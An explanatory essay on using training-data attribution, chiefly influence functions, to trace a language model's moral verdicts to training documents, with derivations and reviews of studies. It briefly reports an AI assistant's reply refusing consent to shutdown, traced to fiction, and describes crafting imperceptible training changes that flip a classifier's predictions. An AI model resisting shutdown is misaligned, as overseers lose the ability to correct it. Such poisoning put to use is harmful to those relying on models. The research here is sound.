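# Training-data attribution as evidence for the sources of a language model's moral judgments

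## What it means to trace a model's moral verdict to its training data

Training-data attribution is a family of methods that estimate which training documents, example answers or preference labels produced a given output of a machine-learning model. The methods are usually used for practical purposes, and *Under the Influence* (2026), a test of such methods, lists debugging models, choosing better data and paying the data's owners. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give moral answers. Attribution could in principle show where those answers come from, and perhaps whether they deserve any trust.

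In an invented case, a user tells a model about a woman who promised a dying friend that she would publish his poems. The friend has since died, nobody else knows about the promise, and keeping it would take a lot of her time. The user asks whether breaking the promise would be wrong or permissible, and the model's answer is "wrong". The user then asks where that answer came from.

The claim that a model's moral verdict comes from its training data is true but nearly useless. The data run to trillions of words, and the model learns from them in stages that differ in what moral content they can contain.

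### The training stages

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one current pipeline in full, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, then a shorter stage on long documents. Text on this scale includes advice columns, sermons, contract law, philosophy papers and novels in which someone keeps a ruinous promise. Much of this text describes conduct without judging it, which may matter because *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of text about animal welfare, found that moralized statements shifted a model more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes did.

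Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model responds to users. It usually starts with example replies to prompts, written by people or another model, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those replies. An example can contain a verdict, such as condemning a broken promise, or show a manner of answering, such as declining to take sides. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same small model on two sets of example replies and then asked it about immigration. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, the average probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, that probability barely changed, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. They suspect that the neutrality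 learned from WildChat came from GPT-3.5's habits, which would make one model's stance a source of another's.

Next come preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a score *r*, fitted so that

P(answer A beats answer B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its starting point. Or they can skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly (direct preference optimization, or DPO).

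The moral content of a preference pair lies in the difference between its two answers. If both answers condemn a woman for breaking her promise, and one is preferred for its clearer prose, a model learns little about promises from the pair. Bhatia and colleagues found that the answers in standard preference datasets often differ little in values, and that training on these datasets did little to change the stances a model had learned from example answers. Stances did change when they used pairs designed to contrast in values. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of three standard preference datasets, found that the most common values in them were knowledge and information seeking, which have little to do with keeping promises.

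The size of a training stage is a poor guide to which stage the user should look at first. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier Olmo model was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, of which 1.6 billion, about one in 2,900, came from post-training. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that post-training can still decide which side a model takes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that distinctions between kinds of moral concern already exist after pretraining, and that post-training reorganizes them rather than creating them. These findings are compatible, because a model can take its stance from post-training while using distinctions it learned in pretraining. In the promise case, the model could have learned the concepts behind "wrong" in pretraining and the firmness of its verdict from a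 few thousand example answers.

### From a verdict to a number

Attribution methods need a quantity to trace. A model does not hold a stored answer to the promise question; it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the user asks for a one-word answer, and "wrong" gets a probability of 0.80 and "permissible" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. The log-odds of the verdict are

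log [P("wrong") / P("permissible")] = log(0.80 / 0.10) = log 8 ≈ 2.08.

A positive number favours "wrong", a negative one favours "permissible", and zero is a tie.

Log-odds are more useful here than plain probabilities, which understate changes near 0 and 1. With only two possible answers, moving from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the chance of the other answer, while moving from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly matters, yet both are changes of one percentage point. In log-odds, the first is a shift of about 0.70 and the second of 0.04. The ratio also cancels changes unrelated to the verdict. If a training document makes one-word answers more likely in general and raises the probability of both words by the same factor, the log-odds don't change.

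A model can express the same verdict in different words ("wrong", "she shouldn't", "that would be a betrayal"). In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore defined an *action likelihood*, the summed probability of all token sequences that express a preference for the same action. Where a company does not release the probabilities, they estimated it by sampling many answers and counting how often each action was preferred. They also averaged over six versions of each question, using three templates with the options in both orders, because some models gave uncertain answers even to easy cases when the wording changed.

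That sensitivity is a serious matter for attribution. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) brought influence calculations to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, where they traced one exact completion of one exact prompt at a time. If the prompt changes, the method traces something else, which might not even be the same verdict.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens, using 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and four models. Trivial edits to the story flipped 7.5% of verdicts, mostly within the range of the models' ordinary inconsistency from run to run. Retelling the same story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. Changes in how they put the task mattered most: across three set-ups, one of them with no answer format at all,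 the verdict matched in only 35.7% of cases.

Yes/no questions pose a subtler problem because the reply "yes" is at once a verdict, a word and, if the prompt lists the options, a position on the page. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these factors by flipping each one independently in 1.35 million trials on ten models. On a scale from −1 to +1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever option came last, but almost no preference between affirming and rejecting. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna appeared unbiased when Huang simply flipped the question, but it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever word or label stood for it.

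An attribution method applied to Sonnet 4.5's "no" could correctly return documents that taught the model to write "no" but have nothing to do with ethics. The natural remedy is to ask both whether breaking the promise is wrong and whether it is permissible, in both orders and several wordings. The answers are then signed so that positive always means "wrong", and the average is traced. Another option is to let the model answer in free text. When models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model classified them, Huang found that the classified decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with an independent graded measure of each model's stance.

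*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which itself uses a forced choice with a one-token answer, points out that human moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and that nobody has settled whether models' judgments shift more.

### Three meanings of "source"

Even with the question fixed, "the source of the answer" can mean three different things, and confusing them causes a fair amount of overstatement.

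In text matching, a source is a training passage that shares words with the answer. Liu and colleagues' OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the rarer ones, and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds on average. If the answer in the promise case includes "a promise is a promise", the system will find pages with that phrase. Those pages may not have influenced the verdict, and Liu and colleagues warn users against reading a match as a cause.

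In the sense of **estimated influence**, a source is a piece of data that scores high on an influence function, which estimates how the output would change if that piece counted for slightly more or less in training. The calculation avoids retraining and can pick out passages that share hardly any words with the answer. Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant refused consent to being shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the top passage was a science-fiction scene about a lonely ship's computer named Hal. For a model with 810 million, the top passages merely shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply. The assistant had gone through post-training, but the calculation covered only the pretrained model, so it could not have found a source in the example answers or preference pairs. *Under the Influence*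 also raises the worry that an influential example may share a property with the query that only happens to accompany the relevant one. For example, a document could score high on the promise question because it is about poets.

**Effect of a change in the data.** A source in this last sense is data whose removal or alteration changes the answer when the model is retrained. The effect of removing a single example is called the leave-one-out effect. Retraining gives the most direct evidence of the three and takes the most compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whole categories of text instead of single documents. Models trained on ordinary discussion of AI misbehaved more often in tests than models trained with that discussion filtered out. Adding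 synthetic stories of well-behaved AIs, about 1% of the tokens, cut the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 9%.

Adding text to the training data is a different experiment from removing it, though. An addition shows that such text *can* move a model, but leaves open whether text already in the corpus produced the original answer. *Small edits, large models* (Gnauck, 2026) has the same limitation. It traced answers about animal welfare to 125 Wikipedia edits by a group of advocates. The edited sections made up 68% of the highest-scoring documents for questions about animal welfare, against 52% for other questions about the same subjects. Further training on the edited text then reduced a model's prediction error on unseen animal-welfare text by 32%. This supports the claim that the edits are the kind of text that can shift a model, but doesn't establish that any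 particular verdict would have been different without them.

### Origins and reasons

Suppose the user does find a source in the strongest sense, and it is a few hundred example answers written by contractors following a style guide. People disagree about whether that counts against the verdict, and their answers depend on how they understand three terms.

A verdict is *reason-tracking* when it depends on the morally relevant features of a case and would change if they did. In the promise case, the verdict should weaken if the friend had released the woman from her promise before he died, but it should not change if he had died on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

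A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief loses support because the process that produced it was insensitive to the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin.

A *vindicating argument* concludes that a belief gains or keeps support because of the process that produced it. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan gives the example of her belief that she is in a lecture hall, which comes from reliable eyesight.

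Reason-tracking is close to what some recent work calls moral competence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes this as the capacity to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind on a proposal for testing it, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that a model can "perform well but not understand". Debunking and vindicating belong to an older debate about human morality. *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* (Sinclair) sorts philosophers into optimists, who think an evolutionary account of morality vindicates it, and pessimists, who think such an account undermines it.

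Such arguments tend to have little evidence behind them when they are about people. Kahane calls the causal premise of an evolutionary debunking argument "an extremely ambitious empirical claim", and he regards the historical stories that Nietzsche and Peter Singer told about moral beliefs as sketchy speculation. No one has a full record of a person's upbringing. Srinivasan imagines a "shadow" self whom a different upbringing gave opposite values, but no one can rerun a person's upbringing to test whether it would have had that effect.

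Researchers can sometimes come close to tracing a model's moral verdict to its training data. Ettinger and colleagues released the data from every stage of Olmo 3's training, along with intermediate versions of the model, so an outsider can inspect that data or train a similar model on different data. This is why a trained model looks much more open than a person to arguments that debunk or vindicate moral judgments by their origins. But many developers keep their data secret, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their largest model at about $2.75 million in computing time, which rules out retraining it for each suspect document. No amount of data will settle whether a process that starts with human writing and ends with contractors' labels is sensitive to moral truth.

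Two questions are therefore in dispute, and a view on one does not commit anybody to a view on the other.

Can anyone find the sources of a moral verdict?

- One view holds that influence functions can calculate them, at least approximately, without retraining.
- A second holds that the resulting scores are too unreliable to identify sources.
- A third holds that many verdicts have no particular source to find, because they rest on a little of everything.

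And would finding a source matter?

- One side holds that a known source can discredit a verdict or support it, much as a witness's history bears on testimony.
- The other holds that a source says little about whether the verdict tracks reasons, which only the model's behaviour across changed cases, or its internal workings, could show.

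## The case that a verdict's sources can be calculated with influence functions

The argument for calculation starts from the leave-one-out effect. In the promise example, this is how much the log-odds of "wrong" would change if someone retrained the model without one document. This gives "source" a precise meaning that doesn't depend on which documents look relevant to a reader. The effect can be positive or negative, so a sermon can count towards the verdict and a forum thread against it.

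The obstacle is the cost of retraining. For Ettinger and colleagues' largest model, checking a shortlist of 1,000 documents would cost about $2.75 billion. Even toy problems require many runs. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) needed about 5,000 retrainings per setting to check their attributions for small networks and 1,617 images of handwritten digits, and they dropped half the images at a time rather than one by one.

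An influence function estimates the same effect without retraining, and its formula follows from ordinary calculus in a few steps.

### Deriving the formula

Let θ stand for the list of the model's parameters and *z* for a training document. The loss *L*(*z*, θ) is a number that is large when a model with those parameters predicts the document badly. For a language model, it is minus the log-probability of the text. Training on *n* documents looks for the parameters θ̂ that make the average loss as small as possible:

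*R*(θ) = (1/*n*) [*L*(*z*₁, θ) + … + *L*(*z*ₙ, θ)], with its minimum at θ̂.

Most later work follows the version of the derivation that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave for machine learning. Instead of removing a document outright, they gave it a small extra weight ε and asked where the minimum goes:

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimizes *R*(θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ).

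Setting ε = 0 gives the existing model. Each document has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so setting ε = −1/*n* cancels *z* exactly and gives the model trained without it. The method calculates how fast the minimum moves at ε = 0 and extrapolates at that rate to ε = −1/*n*.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters must satisfy

∇*R*(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂(ε)) = 0,

where ∇ means the gradient, a list with one slope per parameter. Call the small move in the parameters Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂. The gradient of *R* was zero at θ̂. As the parameters move away it changes at a rate given by the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, so after the move it is roughly *H*Δ. The gradient of *L* has changed a little too, but ε already multiplies it, and the product of two small quantities is small enough to drop. What remains is

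*H*Δ + ε ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

The inverse Hessian *H*⁻¹ converts a push on the parameters into how far they move. A push of the same size moves them less in directions where the loss rises more steeply.

The last step goes from the parameters to the verdict. Let *m*(θ) be the log-odds of "wrong" over "permissible". Its gradient ∇*m*(θ̂) lists how much the log-odds respond to each parameter, and multiplying that response by the move gives

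influence of *z* on the verdict = −∇*m*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

(The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists on either side of it and adding the products.) The expression gives the rate at which the log-odds rise per unit of extra weight on *z*. Multiplying it by −1/*n* gives the predicted change in the log-odds if *z* had been absent from training.

Koh and Liang traced the loss on a test example rather than log-odds, but the derivation doesn't depend on that choice. *Concept Influence* (2026) requires only that the traced behaviour be a differentiable function of the parameters, and log-odds are. Since log-odds are one log-probability minus another, the influence on the verdict is the influence on "wrong" minus the influence on "permissible". *Under the Influence* uses a similar contrast for grammar, ranking training sentences by their influence on a correct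 sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. Whatever the two sentences have in common then tends to cancel.

The formula has a minus sign because ∇*L* points towards higher loss, and extra weight on a document moves the parameters the other way. A positive influence on the log-odds means that more weight on the document would make the model favour "wrong" more strongly, and that removing it would weaken the verdict. Published scores don't all follow this convention. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), traces influence on a loss, so a positive score marks a harmful example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), an early application to language classifiers, reverses the sign so that removing a positive example lowers the model's confidence. Comparing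 two lists of "top" documents therefore requires checking their sign conventions first.

### A model with one parameter

Five documents rate how wrong an act is: 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3. A model with a single parameter θ learns to predict the rating, with loss ½(θ − rating)². The average loss is smallest when θ equals the mean rating, so θ̂ = 1.

The gradient of a document's loss is θ̂ minus its rating, which for the last document is 1 − 3 = −2. The second derivative of every document's loss is 1, so *H* = 1. The traced output is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The influence of the last document is therefore −1 × 1 × (−2) = +2, and the predicted effect of removing it is −1/5 × 2 = −0.4. Retraining without it is easy in this example and gives the mean of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which is 0.5, so the true change is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

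| Rating in the document | Influence on the mean | Predicted change if removed | True change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two documents) | −1 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| 1 (two documents) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

The predictions have the right signs and order, but every nonzero one is a fifth too small. The formula extends the slope at ε = 0 in a straight line, but the exact path, θ̂(ε) = (1 + 3ε)/(1 + ε), is curved. Its slope rises from 2 at ε = 0 to about 3.1 at ε = −0.2, where the document is fully removed.

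The path steepens because the removed document supplied some of the curvature that resists changes to the parameter. Each document supplies a fifth of the curvature, so four fifths remain after the removal, but the formula still divides by the full amount. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives the true value of 0.5. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes this correction for general use. For a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, it divides each document's influence by 1 − *h*, where *h* measures the share of the curvature that the document supplies.

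Rubinstein and Hopkins expect *h* to be too small to matter when training examples far outnumber parameters. Even with billions of documents, however, a model's parameters may rival or outnumber its examples, and a single example can then supply much of the curvature in its own direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted logistic regressions to five sets of images, emails and sounds, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Uncorrected influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled version came close to the true effect in nearly every case. The error can also change the order of the scores, because a document unlike all the others tends to have the largest *h* and so the most understated score. This bias is a problem for tracing a moral verdict, since the source may be just such an unusual document.

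The effect of changing a document is sometimes easier to predict than the effect of removing it. Suppose the rating of 3 becomes a 1. Koh and Liang's formula for an altered example uses the new gradient minus the old one, which here gives a change of −1/5 × (0 − (−2)) = −0.4. The true mean also falls by 0.4, to 0.6, the mean of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The prediction is exact because there are still five documents and the curvature has not changed. This formula suits preference labels, where it is natural to ask what would have happened if a contractor had picked the other answer.

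### Why curvature matters

The Hessian can change which document ranks as most influential only if the model has two or more parameters, because with one parameter it is a single number that scales every document's influence equally.

Suppose the verdict's log-odds respond equally to two parameters, giving a gradient of (1, 1). Let each document's gradient be that of its log-probability (the loss with its sign reversed), so that it points in the direction that extra weight on the document would push the model. Document A has gradient (5, 0) and document B has (0, 1). The plain dot product with the verdict's gradient is 5 for A and 1 for B.

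Now let the Hessian have 10 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 0.1 and 2. The corrected scores are

A: 1 × 0.1 × 5 + 1 × 2 × 0 = 0.5

B: 1 × 0.1 × 0 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 2

and B is now four times as influential as A. The first parameter sits in a steep valley. Much of the training data depends on it, and any move away from its present value makes the model worse at predicting all that data. Document A pushes hard and gets almost nowhere. The second parameter hardly matters to the rest of the corpus, so B's gentle push moves it a long way. In the promise case, A might be one of a great many pages about keeping one's word, and B a rare page about promises to the dead. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the other training points' "resistance".

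They also calculated influences without the Hessian, for a test image of a 7 in a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With the Hessian included, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful, because they looked unlike the test image and made the model less likely to classify it as a 7. Similarity scores miss influences of this kind.

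The derivation of influence functions holds only loosely for neural networks, so more accurate curvature might not have improved attributions there. Hong and colleagues tested this by computing influence with the exact Hessian and with four successively cruder approximations, then comparing each set of scores with the results of retraining. More accurate curvature consistently gave more accurate attributions, though the advantage narrowed as training neared convergence, and all the methods did worse in deeper networks. Their networks were tiny, and they warn that the results may not transfer to the transformers used in language models.

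### From robust statistics to neural networks

The formula is much older than language models. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to find out how robust different estimators are. In the example above, replacing the rating of 3 with 300 would raise the mean to 60.4, while an estimator that discards the highest and lowest ratings would not change. Jaeckel had proposed a similar idea in 1972, called the "infinitesimal jackknife". Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression. Koh and Liang credit Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) with the expression for how the parameters change.

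These statisticians mostly wanted to know whether a conclusion rested on one strange observation, and their datasets were small. Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang wanted to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, so they had to make the calculation practical at a much larger scale. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. They avoided constructing the Hessian by estimating the product *H*⁻¹∇*m* directly, using a known method for multiplying the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. That product is the same for every training document, so it has to be estimated only once per verdict. Each document then needs only its own gradient and one multiplication. Large language models need further approximations.

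Koh and Liang then compared predictions with actual retraining. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images of digits, they removed the 500 images with the largest predicted effects, one at a time, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network that had not converged, the correlation over the top 100 images was 0.86. That is impressive given that the derivation doesn't strictly apply there, but the test was lenient. The network had only 2,616 parameters, and the retraining started from the trained network, not from scratch, which makes the new model more likely to end up near the old one.

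One of Koh and Liang's case studies resembles tracing a suspect verdict. They built a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using the records of about 20,000 people. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model began to misjudge many children in the test data. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when they traced the prediction for one misjudged child, each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. An auditor could have traced the bad prediction to its cause without knowing what to look for. Advocates of calculation hope to do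 the same for moral verdicts.

Koh and Liang also used influence scores to change the predictions of a classifier of dogs and fish. They used the scores to choose changes to training images that were too small to see, then retrained the classifier's top layer. When they targeted each test image separately, altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, and altering ten flipped all but one. This would be hard to explain if the scores only picked out images that resembled the test image. But retraining only the top layer amounts to fitting a logistic regression, where the theory works best.

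### What the derivation assumes

Each step of the derivation depends on a condition that a real language model may not meet.

- **Smoothness.** The loss needs first and second derivatives. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to a loss with a sharp corner, it badly overestimated the effects. A smoothed version of the same loss brought the correlation with retraining up to 0.95.
- **A single optimum.** The derivation treats the average loss as a bowl with one lowest point, where every direction leads upwards. Only then is the Hessian sure to have the inverse that the formula requires, and only then does "the model trained without this document" pick out one model.
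- **Training run to convergence.** The derivation sets the gradient of the average loss to zero at θ̂. If training stopped early, some gradient is left over, and the parameters would go on moving even if nobody changed the data.
- **Small changes.** The formula follows a straight line from ε = 0. Removing one document from a huge corpus may be a small enough step for that, but removing every religious text is not. Koh and Liang left open how to handle the effect of a whole subpopulation.

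Some of these conditions are stricter than they need to be. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analysed the Newton step, a close relative of the influence function. The Newton step updates the Hessian for the removed data and is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in the five-document example. They proved that its estimate lands close to a local minimum of the loss without the removed data, even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped everywhere, as long as it is bowl-shaped near the Newton step and its curvature doesn't change too abruptly on the way. They also found that, for logistic regression on random data with far more examples than parameters, the errors of both methods shrink roughly with the square of the number of examples. These results only partly support the case for calculation, because a network's loss can have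 many local minima and training from scratch might end in a different one.

*Under the Influence* notes that neural networks usually violate the conditions of a single optimum and of convergence. Those who trust the scores and those who don't disagree mainly about how much this damages them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data. One possible response is to claim less for the scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* interprets its scores as measures of how strongly the trained model's preferences respond to extra weight on a sentence, not as direct predictions of retraining. A score could still describe how sensitive the promise verdict is to a document, but the user couldn't infer from it what a model that had never seen the document would have answered.

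### Reading a score for a moral verdict

Suppose the conditions hold well enough, and the highest-scoring document for the promise verdict is a contractor's example reply that condemns a broken promise. The formula predicts that removing it would lower the log-odds of "wrong" by 0.02, from 2.08 (odds of 8 to 1) to 2.06 (about 7.8 to 1). The model would still answer "wrong", so a document can rank first even when the verdict does not depend on it.

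Influence scores add up, so removing about 104 such replies would bring the verdict to a tie. That sum is less reliable than the single score, because removing more documents also removes more of the curvature. In the five-document example, removing the 3 and one of the 1s is predicted to lower the mean by 0.4, but it actually lowers it by 0.67.

At the optimum, the gradients of all the documents in the corpus cancel, so their influences sum to exactly zero, as they do in the example (+2, −1, −1, 0 and 0). The scores therefore cannot be shares of the credit, and the formula gives no basis for a statement such as "12% of this verdict comes from scripture". The two documents with a rating of 1 have no influence because the model already predicts them perfectly, which leaves them with no gradient. So the texts that agree best with a verdict are not necessarily the ones that score highest for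 it.

A document can get a positive score without agreeing with the verdict. When Koh and Liang traced their dog-and-fish classifier's correct identification of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. Similarly, an essay defending broken promises could in principle strengthen the answer "wrong", perhaps by helping the model tell excuses from good reasons. Checking that explanation would require reading the essay and testing the model on other cases, because the formula has no term for the quality of an argument. A careful argument and a piece of abuse with the same gradient would get the same score.

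## How influence calculations are scaled to large language models

Two parts of the influence formula become impractical to compute for a large language model. The first is the product of the inverse Hessian and the verdict's gradient. Koh and Liang's method for estimating it can take thousands of steps, and Grosse and colleagues point out that each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. The second is the gradient of every document that might be a source. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining did, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars. The gradients are also too large to store for the next verdict, because each one contains a number for every parameter in the model. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) put the size of each gradient at 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

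The methods for large models cut one or both of these costs, and what each gives up in return affects what its scores mean.

### Approximating the Hessian

Until 2023, the largest model to which anyone had applied influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters. That year, Grosse and colleagues applied them to a model with 52 billion, using a five-step approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which came from research on faster training.

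1. **Replace the Hessian with a matrix that has an inverse.** In a real network the loss may be flat or even curve downwards in some directions, and then the formula breaks down. Grosse and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters. Its curvature is never negative. They then add a small constant λ, the damping, to the curvature in every direction.
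2. **Treat the layers as independent.** The huge matrix then becomes a set of separate blocks, one per layer.
3. **Split each block into two small matrices.** The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals at its output. If these two are statistically independent, the block factors into one matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs, and inverting those two inverts the whole block. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block has 16 trillion entries. The two factors have 17 million between them.
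4. **Correct the curvature.** The factors supply a set of directions, and the method measures the average squared gradient along each one instead of trusting the value that the factors imply. This helps with language models, where a layer processes many related tokens at once and the independence assumption is doubtful.
5. **Divide.** The method expresses the verdict's gradient in these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back.

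The first four steps happen once per model, and only the fifth is repeated for each new verdict. Grosse and colleagues also covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

Damping can sharply lower the scores of rare documents, which might be the sources a moral inquiry is looking for. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the earlier example with two parameters, the curvatures were 10 and 0.5, so λ would be 0.525. The score of document A, the common kind of page about keeping one's word, falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48. The score of document B, the rare page about promises to the dead, falls from 2 to 0.98. B still ranks first, but its score is now about twice A's instead of four times, because damping gives less weight to the flat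 directions in which a rare document can move the model a long way.

Retraining a large model to check the scores was infeasible, so Grosse and colleagues compared them with the effect of training the existing model a little further, with extra weight on one document and a penalty for drifting from its current parameters and outputs. EK-FAC matched this effect about as well as the older iterative method did, with a fraction of the computation, both on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. Plain dot products of gradients did worse. These results are good evidence that EK-FAC is a sound shortcut for the calculation, but they aren't evidence that the calculation predicts what retraining from scratch would do, and Grosse and colleagues don't claim that they are.

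### Choosing which documents to score

EK-FAC does nothing about the second cost, the documents' gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways round it.

One method picked candidates by word search. It ranked the training passages by the words they shared with the query, giving more weight to rare words (a standard technique called TF-IDF), and calculated influence only for the top 10,000. This takes little computation, but it is circular because it assumes that influential passages share words with the query. In the promise case, the search would keep pages about promises, poems and dying friends but discard a story about loyalty that used none of those words, however much it had shaped the verdict.

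The other was to share the work between queries. A document's gradient doesn't depend on the verdict being studied, so a single pass through the documents can serve many verdicts if the verdicts' gradients fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed these gradients enough to hold hundreds at once, with negligible error. They then scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. They estimated that for most queries, scanning about 5 million passages would be enough to find ten as influential as the best ten from the word search. The scan still covered only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and they expected to have missed some passages with higher scores.

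### What Grosse and colleagues found

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" compared four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The clearest pattern was that, as the models grew, the most influential training passages were related to the text being analyzed more by theme and less by shared words.

The AI assistant's refusal to be shut down is the best-known case. For the largest model, a scene with a lonely computer named Hal ranked first, followed by a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Among the passages found by word search, the top one was a monologue in which the body parts of a chronically ill person argue about getting through the day. These three passages are all about holding on to life but share few words with the reply. For the smallest model, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops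 in colonial America and one about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing".

In another query, closer to moral reasoning, a user proposed a bargain between an assistant's "helpfulness module" and its "harmlessness module": a slightly harmful answer now in exchange for a slightly unhelpful one later. The assistant refused and warned of a "race to the bottom". For the smallest model, the top passage was a comment about parody that happened to contain the same phrase. For the largest, it discussed how to design an AI agent's objectives so that the agent does no damage while it explores. The models differed less on simple factual queries. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the top passages usually contained the answer even for the smallest model.

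If moral verdicts follow the same pattern as the refusals, a large model's answer about the promise may come from texts that don't mention a promise, which text matching would never find. But these examples are illustrations, and Grosse and colleagues had filtered the lists. Passages whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so the researchers left most of them out, without knowing whether these passages were errors or real influences. All four models were also smaller than the one that wrote the assistant's replies.

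Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence carries across languages. They took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for a query about water, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recalculated the passages' influence. In the smallest model the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. A moral judgment given in Korean could therefore have English sources, at least in a large model.

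Influence also depended on word order, which is surprising given this abstraction. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the reply. When the order was flipped, the influence fell to nearly zero. So "breaking a promise to the dead is wrong" might score high for the promise verdict and "it is wrong to break a promise to the dead" close to zero, even though a reader would take them to make the same moral claim.

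Grosse and colleagues also examined how influence is spread over the corpus. They fitted curves to the 500 highest scores from a scan of 5 million passages, and a power law fit best for most queries. Under a power law, doubling the score always divides the number of passages that reach it by the same factor, so the tail thins out slowly and has no maximum score. For the shutdown query, the tail was so heavy that the fitted distribution had an infinite standard deviation. A longer search could well find a passage that scores far higher than any found so far.

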